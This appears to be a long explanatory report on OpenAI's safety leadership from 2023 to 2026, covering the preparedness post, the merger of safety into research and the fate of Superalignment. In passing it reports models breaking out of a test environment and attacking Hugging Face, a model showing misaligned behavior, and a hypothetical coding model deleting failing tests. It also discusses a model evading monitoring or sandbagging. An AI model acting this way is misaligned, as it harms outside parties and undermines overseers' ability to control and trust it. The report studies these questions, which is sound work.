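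Altman probably brought up mental health because OpenAI was then facing several wrongful death lawsuits over ChatGPT. The job advertisement does not mention the subject, and it fits poorly into the Preparedness Framework, which covers only catastrophic harm. OpenAI also requires the harm to be immediate or irremediable before it will track the risk in every major release. A chatbot that slowly worsened many users' depression would probably not qualify. Altman's description was therefore broader than the job, and the new head was unlikely to have much say over mental health, the problem then bringing OpenAI the most wrongful death lawsuits.

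OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* advertisement offered a base salary of $555,000 plus equity. This was a single figure, although some coverage implied it was the top of a range, and Fortune's headline rounded it to $550,000. The salary attracted a lot of attention, but it was less unusual inside OpenAI. *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, OpenAI's posting for a more junior job on the same team, offered $380,000 to $500,000, so the head's base salary was only 11% above the top of that range. The difference in equity may have been larger, but OpenAI did not publish the amounts.

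The new head would lead a small team and be directly responsible for its threat models, tests of AI capabilities, and protections. In cybersecurity, for example, the team might start by describing how a criminal gang with few skilled members could use AI to break into hospital networks. It would then build a test to measure whether a model could carry out such an attack on a practice network, and work with other teams on protections, such as a monitoring system that detects the gang's requests and closes its account. The head had to make sure that the tests and protections addressed the dangers identified in the threat models.

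OpenAI also wanted tests that were precise and could keep up with "rapid product cycles". These aims can conflict. A laboratory study of whether a model helps novices grow a dangerous virus may take months, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 about a month apart. A head of preparedness would often have to decide how much to infer from a quick test about a complicated danger that takes longer to study.

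### Duties without a veto

The advertisement gave the head an advisory role, making sure that test results informed launch decisions, but no right to delay or block a release. Job advertisements don't usually set out who can overrule whom, so the omission would mean little by itself. But the 2025 framework gave the head no such right either, and OpenAI never announced adding one.

OpenAI did not mention the Safety Advisory Group in the advertisement. Candela had reportedly chaired the group while running preparedness, but his successor would need its approval for the team's threat models. The advertisement listed "governance" among the functions the new head would work with, which suggests that OpenAI meant to keep the split it had made in 2025 between technical work and governance.

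OpenAI also didn't say who the head of preparedness would report to. It placed the job in the Safety Systems department, which Johannes Heidecke led at the time, so he was probably the new head's manager. Altman's personal involvement in the search may have mattered as much as the formal reporting line, because a head of preparedness who can call the chief executive directly can report bad news even if their manager doesn't want to pass it on.

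Much of the job depended on teams that the head of preparedness would not control. If the head wanted another filter added to a model before release and the product team objected that it would make the service too slow, nothing in the advertisement would allow the head to overrule them. The head could try to persuade the team, or take the problem to Heidecke or the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI seems to have understood the need for persuasion, since it asked for someone who could "align diverse stakeholders around safety decisions". If persuasion failed, the head would still be responsible for the incomplete protections.

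The head of preparedness was employed at will, so OpenAI could end the job at any time, and it could also change the salary based on the company's results. These terms are ordinary for an American technology company, but they give the head little protection when opposing the chief executive. A fixed term or a right of appeal to the directors would have made it harder to remove a head who did so.

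### Scandinaro's appointment

Altman announced on February 3, 2026 that Scandinaro had the job (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*, Bloomberg). This was about five and a half weeks after Altman posted about the search. The position had been empty for more than ten months, but the quick hire suggests that OpenAI had chosen to run preparedness without a head and then changed its mind, rather than spending most of that time struggling to find a candidate.

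Scandinaro had worked at two of OpenAI's main competitors. The dates here come from his LinkedIn profile, as reported in StartupTalky's *OpenAI Brings in Ex-Anthropic Talent Ahead of Launch of Powerful AI Systems* (2026). He was a product manager at Google DeepMind from September 2022 to May 2025, working on synthetic data (artificially generated training material) for Gemini models. He then spent about nine months on Anthropic's technical staff, on an AI safety team according to Tang. Earlier, he had worked at Everyday Robots, the data analysis company Palantir and Unity Technologies, which makes software for building video games.

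Scandinaro's background differed from those of Madry, who was a professor, and Candela, who had spent years managing machine learning teams. Scandinaro does not appear to have run a company's safety program before. But OpenAI had asked for experience of either leading technical teams or driving projects across departments, and product managers often do the latter. That experience was probably useful in a job that depended so much on other people's cooperation.

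Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate" he had met for the role and wrote that he would sleep better that night. Altman also expected to work closely with him on changes across the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro thanked his colleagues at Anthropic, warned that AI carried "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm", and added that there was a lot of work to do and not much time to do it.

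Altman's strong public backing probably gave Scandinaro some practical authority at the start, because colleagues who considered refusing his requests knew what Altman had said about him. It is harder to tell how long that authority lasted. Reports of the appointment do not specify the changes Altman had in mind, so outsiders can't check whether the two men made them.

OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to hire from Anthropic. Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Tang that Anthropic's attention to guardrails had helped it win business customers. If so, hiring a safety executive from Anthropic could help OpenAI's sales as well as its safety. The hire alone is therefore weak evidence of how much power OpenAI intended to give him, though the company could sincerely have wanted both.

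### The reports of July and August 2026

In July, OpenAI merged safety with research under a new vice president, Mia Glaese, and Heidecke was leaving, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had also disbanded the preparedness team at the end of that month. Weeks earlier, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

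The newspaper published its story in mid-August, and other outlets soon repeated it. They reported that OpenAI had given the team's work to senior staff in existing groups, with different people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. According to The Next Web, Scandinaro was staying at the company to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

Accounts of OpenAI's reasons differ somewhat. The Next Web and Engadget both wrote that the company called the change streamlining ahead of its planned stock market listing. Altman had told staff to spend less time on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, also based on the Financial Times, cited OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said that more capable technology needed "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would bring research, safety, security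 and model development closer together.

A company can streamline and integrate at the same time. But if OpenAI mainly wanted to save money and attention, the number of people working on catastrophic risks should have fallen, whereas if it mainly wanted to bring them closer to the model builders, the number should have stayed about the same or grown. OpenAI has not published staff numbers for the team. Engadget mentioned "staff cuts", while The Next Web wrote that nobody seemed to have lost a job. Brockman's explanation would fit the July merger just as well, so he may not have been talking specifically about preparedness.

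OpenAI's denial became public on August 18. A spokesperson told Engadget and The Next Web that the company had not disbanded the team. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web noted that the company had not previously named the executive in charge of this work.

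Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) carried the statement with an apology for inaccurate information. Engadget also wrote that it understood Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness and that this was the only change to the team. It gave no source for either claim, and neither was in the spokesperson's quoted statement.

Engadget's apology is weaker evidence than it looks, because Engadget had not investigated the team itself but had repeated the Financial Times and then accepted OpenAI's answer. The public evidence is therefore the Financial Times report, which relied at least partly on unnamed people, and OpenAI's denial. OpenAI knows its own organization better than any reporter, but it had an obvious interest in denying the story weeks after the Hugging Face attack and shortly before a stock market listing.

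### What the two sides agree on

Both sides say that separate senior people are in charge of biology and cybersecurity, and neither claims that OpenAI stopped studying catastrophic risks. The outlets that covered the dispute agree that Scandinaro lost the post and stayed at the company, and OpenAI has not publicly disputed this.

The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether the people doing this work still form one team. The Financial Times reports that they belong to existing groups with other responsibilities. OpenAI says that it still has a preparedness team and that the research leaders answer to Jain, but its spokesperson did not say whether those leaders and their staff all belonged to the team, or who ran it from day to day.

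OpenAI had already divided the work by subject. An older job posting, *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, mentioned "Bio and Cyber Leads" with whom the new employee would work. Separate leads had therefore existed alongside a single preparedness team, so their existence in August does not prove that the team had been disbanded. It is consistent with Engadget's account, in which OpenAI removed the head and left the rest of the team alone, but also with one in which each lead moved to a different group and took some of the staff.

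Later job postings help OpenAI's case only slightly. In October 2026, its website still had an advertisement for a researcher on self-improvement that included the words "Preparedness is hiring", which would be odd if it had closed the team in July. But OpenAI had used similar wording in June, and companies often leave old text in their postings after a reorganization.

A list of the team's members and their managers would settle much of the dispute. Without one, the safest conclusion is that the team lost its dedicated head and may no longer be a separate team. Losing the dedicated head matters even if the team still exists, because Jain is responsible for safety in general and so has less time for catastrophic risks than Scandinaro, who worked only on them.

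There are reasonable arguments for dividing the work. The Next Web pointed out that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, and that specialists who work alongside engineers may notice problems earlier. A biologist and a network security expert also need different tests, and neither gains much from a manager who understands only the other's field.

The main argument against dividing the preparedness work is that the risks interact. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI warned that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act for long periods without direction might get around the company's own monitoring. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk, including biological ones. The cybersecurity lead might judge the hacking skills manageable while the biology lead relies on the same monitoring to catch people asking about weapons,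 so somebody has to notice that the first lead's judgment affects the second lead's work.

Under OpenAI's account, Jain could do this because all the research leaders report to the same person. Before the denial, The Next Web claimed in its original article that no single team now had the whole picture. That criticism is weaker if OpenAI described the reporting lines correctly, but it would still apply if Jain sees only summaries from each lead, since the link between two risks can easily be lost when each lead writes about one of them.

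### Scandinaro's new work

Scandinaro's new focus is reportedly recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. As head of preparedness, he already had to cover this risk and two others, so his responsibilities narrowed to one of the three. The Next Web described the new job as narrower but probably harder.

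The framework gives some idea of why it is hard. OpenAI rates a model High in this category if it helps as much as giving every researcher at the company a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. A model is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. At that pace, an advance as large as the one from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's reasoning models, could take about four weeks. OpenAI worries that new dangers would then appear faster than its staff could find and deal with them.

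OpenAI calls the speed test a lagging indicator because a company can confirm a pace sustained for months only after those months have passed. Someone in charge of the subject would need to find earlier signs. The advertised research job includes tracking how far AI has come toward automating the work of OpenAI's own technical staff, testing whether monitors can catch a model that deliberately does badly on a test or hides what it is trying to do, and designing ways to check that companies or countries are keeping to a future agreement on AI safety.

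This may be more than enough work for one executive, and it became more urgent as models improved. OpenAI could have moved Scandinaro because it thought this risk needed his full attention, because it no longer wanted a separate head of preparedness, or because the arrangement was not working. Neither he nor the company appears to have explained the change publicly.

Scandinaro may be the research leader for self-improvement whom OpenAI mentioned in August, in which case he would report to Jain. But the spokesperson did not name the people in those jobs, and Scandinaro could just as well be working on self-improvement without leading it.

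OpenAI moved both Scandinaro and Madry to other jobs within a year and announced neither change publicly at the time. Madry went from preparedness to research on reasoning, but Scandinaro kept working on one of the dangers he had been hired to prepare for, so his move is weaker evidence that OpenAI wanted him away from safety decisions. Still, it left the company with no one whose title covered all the risks in the framework.

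The Next Web reported that Scandinaro held the post for around five months. The period from the announcement on February 3 to the end of July was just under six months, but he may have started work later in February, which would explain the shorter figure. Either way, he held the post for less time than Madry or Candela.

### The title and the framework in December 2026

Scandinaro almost certainly does not hold the title in December 2026. The latest public information about it seems to be Engadget's update of August 18, and there is no sign that OpenAI has since returned the title to him or given it to anyone else. It is unclear whether the company still intends to fill the post. Because the duties remain, the time since the end of July counts as a second vacancy, a little over four months long by early December.

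The vacancy also leaves a gap in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which gives the head of preparedness a role in proposing changes. Unless the company has reassigned that duty, nobody has held it since the summer, though others can still propose changes.

Ownership of the Preparedness Framework is less clear. The 2025 advertisement made the head responsible for the framework's technical strategy and for refining it, while the framework itself assigns oversight to the Safety Advisory Group. The October posting assigns its maintenance to the preparedness team. There is no head of preparedness, and the advisory group has had no publicly named chair since Agarwal left, so these documents don't identify a particular person as the owner. Jain is the most likely candidate because the research leaders report to Jain, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

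This uncertainty came at a bad time, because OpenAI announced its revision of the framework on the same day as its denial. The executive quoted in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) is Pachocki, who may have led the revision or may just have been the most senior technical person available to explain it.

The work continued in the autumn. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should prepare structured safety documents before continuing any major training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It compared these documents to the evidence the aviation and nuclear industries prepare to show that a system is safe. OpenAI said it was "working on a framework" to turn the practice into rules, but did not make clear whether these would be part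 of the new Preparedness Framework or separate.

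## OpenAI's heads of safety systems

The preparedness team belonged to a larger OpenAI department, Safety Systems, which three people have led. Lilian Weng left OpenAI in November 2024, Johannes Heidecke announced his departure in July 2026, and Saachi Jain then took over as interim head. A reorganization accompanying Heidecke's exit put all the safety teams under Mia Glaese, a research executive, and revived an old argument about whether the people who judge a model's risks should answer to the people who build it.

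### Lilian Weng

OpenAI's Safety Systems department grew out of the post of head of trust and safety, which Dave Willner left in July 2023. By December the company had stopped looking for a replacement and was dividing the work among three teams, Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), which relayed a report by The Information.

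Weng joined OpenAI in 2018 after working as a data scientist and software engineer at Facebook, Dropbox and the lending company Affirm. The exact date she became head of safety systems is unclear. She held the post by May 2024, when OpenAI named her to its new Safety and Security Committee, so she served for at least six months. If she started in December 2023, she served for about 11 months.

Weng's responsibilities grew during 2024. After Madry's reassignment she shared responsibility for preparedness with Candela, and by October she was vice president of research and safety. Rafieyan wrote in a Business Insider profile, *Lilian Weng, vice president of research and safety at OpenAI*, that OpenAI was then consolidating its safety research under her. She also remained on the committee. Neither of her successors is known to have combined so many roles.

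Weng left to cofound Thinking Machines Lab, an AI startup, with other former OpenAI researchers, including Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

### Johannes Heidecke

Heidecke was promoted from within OpenAI, which he had joined in 2021 as an AI safety analyst. He worked on alignment, tests of dangerous capabilities and rule-based rewards, according to The Next Web. A rule-based reward is a training score based on whether a model's answer follows written rules, such as a rule that refusals should be brief and not lecture the user.

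Heidecke's tenure was probably shorter than the two years The Next Web reported. Zeff (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, the Wired article that broke the news, that Heidecke took over in 2024 after Weng had left. Since Weng left in November, he would have started in the last weeks of the year and served about 20 months. Two years could be right if Weng had handed him the department that summer and kept only her broader job as vice president, but no report describes such a handover.

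The end date is clearer. Heidecke told staff in the week of July 6, 2026 that he was leaving, and Wired reported it that Friday. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, in the AI newsletter aidatumpoint, gave his last day as the end of July. Jain may have taken over his duties before then, but that would shorten Heidecke's tenure by three weeks at most.

The reports do not explain why he left, and the order of events is uncertain. Wired wrote that he left after the reorganization. The Next Web wrote that too, but also that the reorganization followed his exit. He might have left because he disliked the new structure, or the company might have changed the structure because it knew he was leaving. Wired did not report where he was going next.

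One unnamed source told Axios in August that people saw the summer's departures as "a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership". This is very weak evidence about how well Heidecke did his job, because the article was mainly about commercial executives, such as the chief revenue officer, and the source did not single him out.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the same week even though, as Zeff noted, the company said the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behavior compared with earlier ones. There is no public record of what Heidecke had recommended about the launch.

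Two heads of safety systems, Weng and Heidecke, have left in about 20 months. That is a lot for a senior post, but much less than Gizmodo suggested when it joked that leading safety at OpenAI was like drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers. Gizmodo's list of departures mixes several different jobs. It leaves out Weng, and Heidecke is the only person on it who was head of safety systems.

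### How OpenAI merged safety with research

The merger took place in two steps. Altman oversaw safety himself until March 2026, when he handed it to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026), a second-hand account of a story in The Information. From then on, Heidecke's department was part of Chen's organization.

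Glaese was a vice president of research and the head of alignment. According to a profile by Antoine Buteau, her teams also handled capability evaluations and human data, the examples and ratings people produce for training models. In a July memo, Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, would replace Heidecke on an interim basis and also report to Glaese, who reports to Chen.

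The head of safety systems is now further from the chief executive. Before March, the safety organization could take a worrying test result directly to Altman. This route now goes from Jain to Glaese to Chen to Altman. Jain could still go around Glaese and Chen, and results that fall under the Preparedness Framework can also go through the Safety Advisory Group.

In the memo, Chen attributed the change to increasing demands on safety. He wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and had greatly shortened its release cycles, which made safety work harder than ever to coordinate. In a separate statement to Wired, he said that safety work should be part of developing new models, with "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

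A delay in giving the safety team a new model matters more when the company releases models faster. In a hypothetical case, a company takes 12 weeks to prepare a finished model for release, and the safety team receives it after four. The team then has eight weeks to test it. If the company cuts the 12 weeks to five, the same delay leaves one week. Safety staff who work with the model's builders from the start don't lose those four weeks.

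But a company could also solve this problem by guaranteeing its testers a minimum period before each launch. Chen treated the faster pace as something the safety teams had to adapt to, but a colleague, David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 launches, thought the pace itself was the problem. Robinson had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He resigned after three and a half years and wrote in The Atlantic in October that the company rushed from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care. He blamed the culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. If Robinson is right, a new reporting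 line will do little good unless the new managers are also willing to slow down.

### Whether this was the second such merger

The Next Web wrote that OpenAI had folded its safety organization into a structure under a research lead for the second time in less than two years, but did not say when the first time was.

In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team and moved the researchers into the wider research arm. The change involved only that team, and Safety Systems and Preparedness remained separate.

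The consolidation under Weng in 2024 fits the timing better. That September, OpenAI announced that it had reorganized its research, safety and policy teams to bring them closer together, and by October Weng had the same title that Glaese received in 2026. The Next Web was therefore wrong to call Glaese's role newly created, at least as far as the title goes. But in 2024 OpenAI gave more research to Weng, who already ran safety systems, while in 2026 it gave safety to a research executive.

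The move from Altman to Chen in March 2026 matches the description most closely because it put the safety organization under a research leader. But The Next Web was probably referring to 2024, since "less than two years" would be an odd way to describe the four months between March and July 2026. The claim is roughly right in either case, though the March and July changes look more like two stages of one merger than a repeat of an earlier experiment.

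### The argument over reporting lines

The case for merging is strongest for problems that arise during training. If a coding model starts deleting the tests it fails, a safety researcher who notices in the second week can change the reward so that the model no longer gains from deleting them. A researcher who first sees the finished model can only ask for a filter, more training or a later launch, all of which are harder for the company to grant. A safety team with no power to block a release may therefore achieve more by being involved from the start.

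The merger is also easier to defend because OpenAI put the safety teams under Glaese, who had been in charge of alignment, rather than under someone focused only on capabilities or sales.

According to The Next Web, critics of the merger argue that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less leverage to delay or block a product. If Jain's staff want three more weeks to test a model, they must first convince Glaese, who also has research goals to meet, and then perhaps Chen, whose organization built the model. Without ordering anyone to change a finding, either could ask for another round of review, move staff to a different project or promote people who cause fewer delays. Employees who expected this might word their warnings more mildly.

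The previous arrangement had a similar conflict of interest. Altman wants successful launches at least as much as Chen does, and he makes the final decision on releases. When OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers in 2024, Holmes wrote in The Information that the new structure seemed to concentrate more power directly under Altman. Two years later, critics objected when he handed safety to someone else. Both complaints are reasonable, because both lines of management lead to people with a stake in the launch.

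The directors come closest to being independent, and Weng's committee seat gave her regular access to them. Giving Jain a similar right to report to the directors would address much of the criticism without separating safety staff from the models they work on. OpenAI has not announced any such arrangement.

The merger may have changed the evidence that reaches the people who decide on releases, because research managers now have more say over which tests the safety teams run, when they run them and how firmly they state the results. It did not change anyone's formal authority over releases.

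### What could settle it

The most useful evidence would be a record of several launches before and after the merger, showing when safety staff first had access to each model, what changes they asked for, and how their managers responded. If the merger works as Chen hopes, safety staff should get access earlier and more of the changes should happen during training. If the critics are right, requests for delay should become rarer or be refused more often, even though the models are no safer. Counting delayed launches would not be enough, because a company that fixes problems early also has fewer reasons to delay.

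The attack on Hugging Face is a partial test of whether safety teams should merge more closely with research or report separately. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which described the company's own technical report. Those signs probably appeared after Chen took over the safety teams but before Glaese did. The case for a closer merger would be stronger if researchers had the signs in their logs and safety staff never saw them, while the case for a separate reporting line would be stronger if safety staff raised the alarm and a research manager set it aside. The public record does not yet show which happened, and both may have.

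In August, OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that the model might have reached the critical level in cybersecurity. This counts somewhat in favor of the merged structure, because it shows that the company could still hold back a model within weeks of the change. But the decision came just after a public embarrassment, and The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had not said who made the decision. A pause that Jain's staff requested and Glaese supported would be much better evidence about the reporting line than one that Altman ordered under outside pressure.

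Outsiders may soon be able to learn more. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that four organizations would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce test AI models, and the fourth, Goodfire, studies how models work internally. The protocols cover discussions with employees, disputes with the company and the publication of results. Assessors who can talk to employees could ask whether anyone had softened or withdrawn a warning, which they couldn't learn from testing the models alone. But OpenAI describes the assessments as covering its models and safeguards, so the assessors may not look at how managers handle disagreement.

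The critics' view still lacks some evidence. Gizmodo, despite its joke, wrote in July that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster and explaining it away afterwards. Robinson's essay in October added an insider's judgment about the pace of launches, but the coverage of it mentions no case in which Glaese or Chen overruled the safety teams.

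### Whether Jain's appointment became permanent

OpenAI named Jain interim head of safety systems in July 2026, and The Next Web reported that the company was looking for a permanent replacement for Heidecke. In an August 18 statement to Engadget and The Next Web, a spokesperson denied that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team. The spokesperson also called Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim".

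This could mean that OpenAI had made the appointment permanent within six weeks. It could also be shorthand, since the spokesperson was explaining who supervised the work on catastrophic risks and had no reason to mention that Jain's position was temporary. "Head of safety" also differs slightly from "head of safety systems", although journalists had used both titles for Heidecke. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a permanent appointment or named anyone else by early December.

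Jain therefore still counts as interim head, with just under five months in the role so far. The uncertainty may also matter inside the company, because an interim head who wants the permanent job has a reason to avoid arguments with the managers who will make the appointment, probably including Glaese and Chen. If OpenAI has already decided privately, that pressure is weaker than it looks from outside.

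Jain's job also seems to have grown. In July, OpenAI still had a separate head of preparedness, but by August the research leaders for each catastrophic risk reported to Jain. Jain is now directly responsible for much of the work that Scandinaro had led.

### Model policy and ethics

Two leaders of smaller functions also left during this period. Andrea Vallone led model policy, a safety research team that helped decide how ChatGPT should respond to users in a mental health crisis. According to Kolter's testimony in techyes' *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, the team also develops the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI* reported that Vallone told colleagues in the autumn of 2025 of plans to leave at the end of the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this and said it was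 looking for a replacement.

Altman mentioned mental health when he advertised for a head of preparedness that December, perhaps partly because the company was about to lose the person who led much of its research on the subject.

Chloé Bakalar, formerly chief ethicist at Meta, joined OpenAI as AI ethics lead in August 2025 and left in July 2026. OpenAI did not announce her departure, which became public in August through a Financial Times story carried in Female Invest's *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. The company does not appear to have named a successor.

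Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* reports that Bakalar was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist. If this is correct, the resignation left OpenAI without one, though employees in other teams may still work on ethical questions. By contrast, when Heidecke left, his department still had its staff and an interim leader.

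## OpenAI's alignment leaders and their disbanded teams

Heidecke's department continued after he left, but three other OpenAI teams (Superalignment, AGI Readiness and mission alignment) ended when their leaders left or changed jobs. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI system about as capable as a person at most tasks. Journalists have sometimes treated mission alignment as a new version of Superalignment because the names sound alike, but the two teams did very different work. OpenAI also had a separate post, head of alignment, which continued after Superalignment closed.

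### The promise to Superalignment

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023) said that nobody at the company knew how to control an AI system much smarter than people, and announced a new team that would try to solve the problem within four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, already its head of alignment, led the team. Most of Leike's earlier team joined him, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

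The usual ways of aligning a model rely on people judging its answers, but people cannot reliably judge the work of something far more intelligent. The team therefore planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and then have it do a huge amount of that research. The plan included using AI to help people assess other AI systems, and automating the search for bad behavior and for signs of problems inside a model. The team would also deliberately train some models to be misaligned, to test whether its methods detected them.

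This required a lot of computing power, or compute. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", which Leike said at the time was not a small amount.

OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute was smaller than it sounded, because the percentage applied to what the company had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the promise was for 20 units in total, or five a year if spread evenly over four years. If OpenAI had grown enough to use 400 units in the fourth year, five units would be just over 1% of that year's compute.

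It was also unclear when the team would receive the computing power. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a person familiar with the team's work who said nobody ever told the team how to calculate its share. The promise could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. It had to rely on OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but the leadership routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

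The several sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, but Leike wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. The team was therefore very likely short of compute. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its promise, since the four years had barely begun when the team closed, and the company could in theory have provided most of the compute later. OpenAI had also promised the compute for work on aligning superintelligence, which it expected many teams to contribute to, and had not explicitly reserved it for this team alone.

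OpenAI later described the promise more broadly. In their July 2024 letter, the senators asked whether the company would honor its commitment to spend 20% of its computing resources on AI safety research (US Senate, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise to put 20% toward "safety-related research" over multiple years, NDTV reported. That could include work on making ChatGPT safer, which OpenAI had described in 2023 as additional to the new team's work. Kwon may just have been using the senators' wording, but under that broader wording, OpenAI could keep its promise without devoting much computing power to work on superintelligence.

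The four years end in July 2027. OpenAI does not appear to have published any figures that would let outsiders check its progress.

### Why compute is a measure of authority

A research leader can choose which questions to study, but a vice president who refuses the team's request for more chips in effect decides which ones it can answer. In December 2023, the Superalignment team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. The obvious next step is to try this on larger models. If that takes 1,000 chips for two weeks, a leader who controls only 100 needs 20 weeks, and by then the company may have released the model that the experiment was about.

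The compute a leader's team receives is a better sign of the leader's standing than a title or public praise, because chips running alignment experiments cannot serve ChatGPT's customers at the same time. People inside the company can also easily measure the amount, whereas influence over a launch is mostly a matter of opinion.

The refusals don't prove that the leadership was singling out safety. Some of the requests may have been for weak experiments, and other researchers at OpenAI have had similar trouble. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* described internal projects in 2026 that struggled to compete with ChatGPT for computing credits. But the promise of 20% was supposed to protect Superalignment from this kind of competition, and its leaders had no way to enforce it.

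Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for compute. He lost that capital in November 2023, when he voted with the board to fire Altman. After Altman's return, Sutskever gave up his board seat and never returned to work, though he formally left only in May 2024. Five sources said the team's compute problems got worse after the failed firing. Another said the problems had existed from the start, which makes it harder to explain them simply as punishment for Sutskever's vote.

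Sutskever reportedly kept leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources denied this and said he no longer had access to its work. If they are right, he led Superalignment for less than five months. Leike led it for just over ten months, but he was head of alignment for longer because he had held that title before the team existed.

### Leike's resignation

Leike and Sutskever left in the same week, and Fortune (2024) was already covering both exits on May 15. Kahn dates Leike's resignation to Friday, May 17, but that was the day Leike explained why he had resigned.

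*Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's main priorities "for quite some time". He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. He urged his former colleagues to change the culture themselves.

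Sutskever, by contrast, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. At the time, OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticized the company. Altman said that he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Even so, a polite farewell in the spring of 2024 is weak evidence that someone left happy. Leike's criticism is somewhat more credible because he may have thought it would cost him money.

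Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI had to keep "elevating" its safety work as its models improved. According to Kahn, the approach they described emphasized testing models under development much more than theories about how to make future ones safe. This suggests that Leike was right that they disagreed over priorities, whichever side had the better argument. Researchers can learn a lot by testing existing models, and they cannot yet test any method on a superintelligence. But OpenAI had created Superalignment because it expected methods that work on current models to fail on much smarter ones, and tests of current models might not reveal those failures in time.

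OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, said in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that some were able to continue similar work in their new teams. But he also estimated that, of about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety, only about 16 were left by August. He had resigned in April, so he was probably relying partly on friends who still worked there. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record but gave no figure of its own.

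Leike soon joined Anthropic.

### John Schulman

John Schulman, another cofounder, led alignment after Leike. The day he took over is not clear from the public record. He announced his own departure in early August, so if he took over when Leike left in mid-May, he held the post for less than three months. His tenure was one of the shortest of any safety executive at OpenAI.

Schulman said he was moving to Anthropic to "deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*). That is a strange reason for a head of alignment to leave, unless the job involved more management than research. He had worked at OpenAI for almost nine years and played a major part in launching ChatGPT, so he may well have wanted to go back to research, as Candela did the following year. He may also have thought Anthropic was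 a better place to do it.

Schulman did not criticize OpenAI when he left for Anthropic, and he wrote that his old teams would thrive without him. Altman called him a brilliant researcher and a great friend. Schulman left Anthropic after about six months to join Murati's startup, according to Obsolete. His short stay at Anthropic makes it harder to treat his exit from OpenAI as a judgment on OpenAI in particular.

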